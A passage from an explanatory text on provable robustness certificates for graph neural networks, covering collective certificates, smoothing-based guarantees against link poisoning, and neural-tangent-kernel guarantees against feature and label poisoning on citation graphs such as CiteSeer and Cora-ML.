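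Real receptive fields do overlap, so Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, let an optimiser distribute the budget. Let bₘ be the number of words changed at paper m, and let pₙ be the smallest number of changes for which paper n has no certificate. The optimiser looks for the bₘ that cause the most losses under two rules:

- The bₘ add up to no more than the budget.
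- Paper n counts as lost only if the changes within its receptive field add up to at least pₙ.

Allowing fractional values of bₘ makes the problem quick to solve. It can overstate the losses but not understate them, so the guarantee remains valid. Schuchardt and colleagues' method can start from any single-paper certificate and can also include a limit on how many papers the attacker controls.

Counting the budget correctly raised the average number of certifiable word changes on CiteSeer from 7 to 351, with the same model and single-paper certificates. That is about one change for every six papers in CiteSeer's largest component, and it doesn't mean that a typical paper withstands 351 changes aimed at it.

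The collective guarantee's advantage over separate ones depends on receptive fields being small. When the attacker can add links, each field must include every paper an allowed change could bring within reach. If links can go anywhere, each field covers nearly the whole graph, and little of the advantage remains.

### Proofs against poisoning

The certificates so far assume that the model was trained before the attack. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (Wang, Pang and Dong, 2023) extends smoothing to poisoned links by treating training and prediction as one procedure. The method adds noise to the graph, trains a new model on each noisy copy, and takes a vote among the models. The calculation for a changed bit still applies, because it does not depend on what happens between the input and the vote.

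The method requires training many models. Wang and colleagues flip links and non-links with the same probability, so the noise has to be very weak. Even a probability of 0.001 gives each Cora-ML paper almost three false neighbours on average. With that much noise, certifying a prediction against a single changed link requires 99.95% of the votes, and proving that share with 99% confidence takes about 9,200 trained models that all agree. The same models can be used for every test paper, and a GCN trains quickly on a graph this small, but the method would take a great deal of computation on a large one.

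Wang and colleagues developed these certificates to improve attacks. Predictions for papers with the smallest certified budgets are likely to be the easiest to change, so the attack gives those papers more weight in its loss. A defender who publishes a certificate for each paper may therefore help attackers choose targets.

Other work avoids training thousands of models by analysing training mathematically. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch and colleagues (2024) use the neural tangent kernel, a formula that describes the result of training very wide networks. With it, they write the attacker's choice of poisoned node features and the training that follows as a single optimisation problem, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) do the same for label poisoning, where the attacker changes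 the topics of some training papers, and derive guarantees both for individual predictions and for sets of predictions taken together.

These proofs hold for networks wide enough for the formula to be accurate, so they don't necessarily apply to a GCN with 16 hidden units, like Kipf and Welling's. They also cover changes to features and labels, not to links, so they don't protect against the false citations that Metattack adds.
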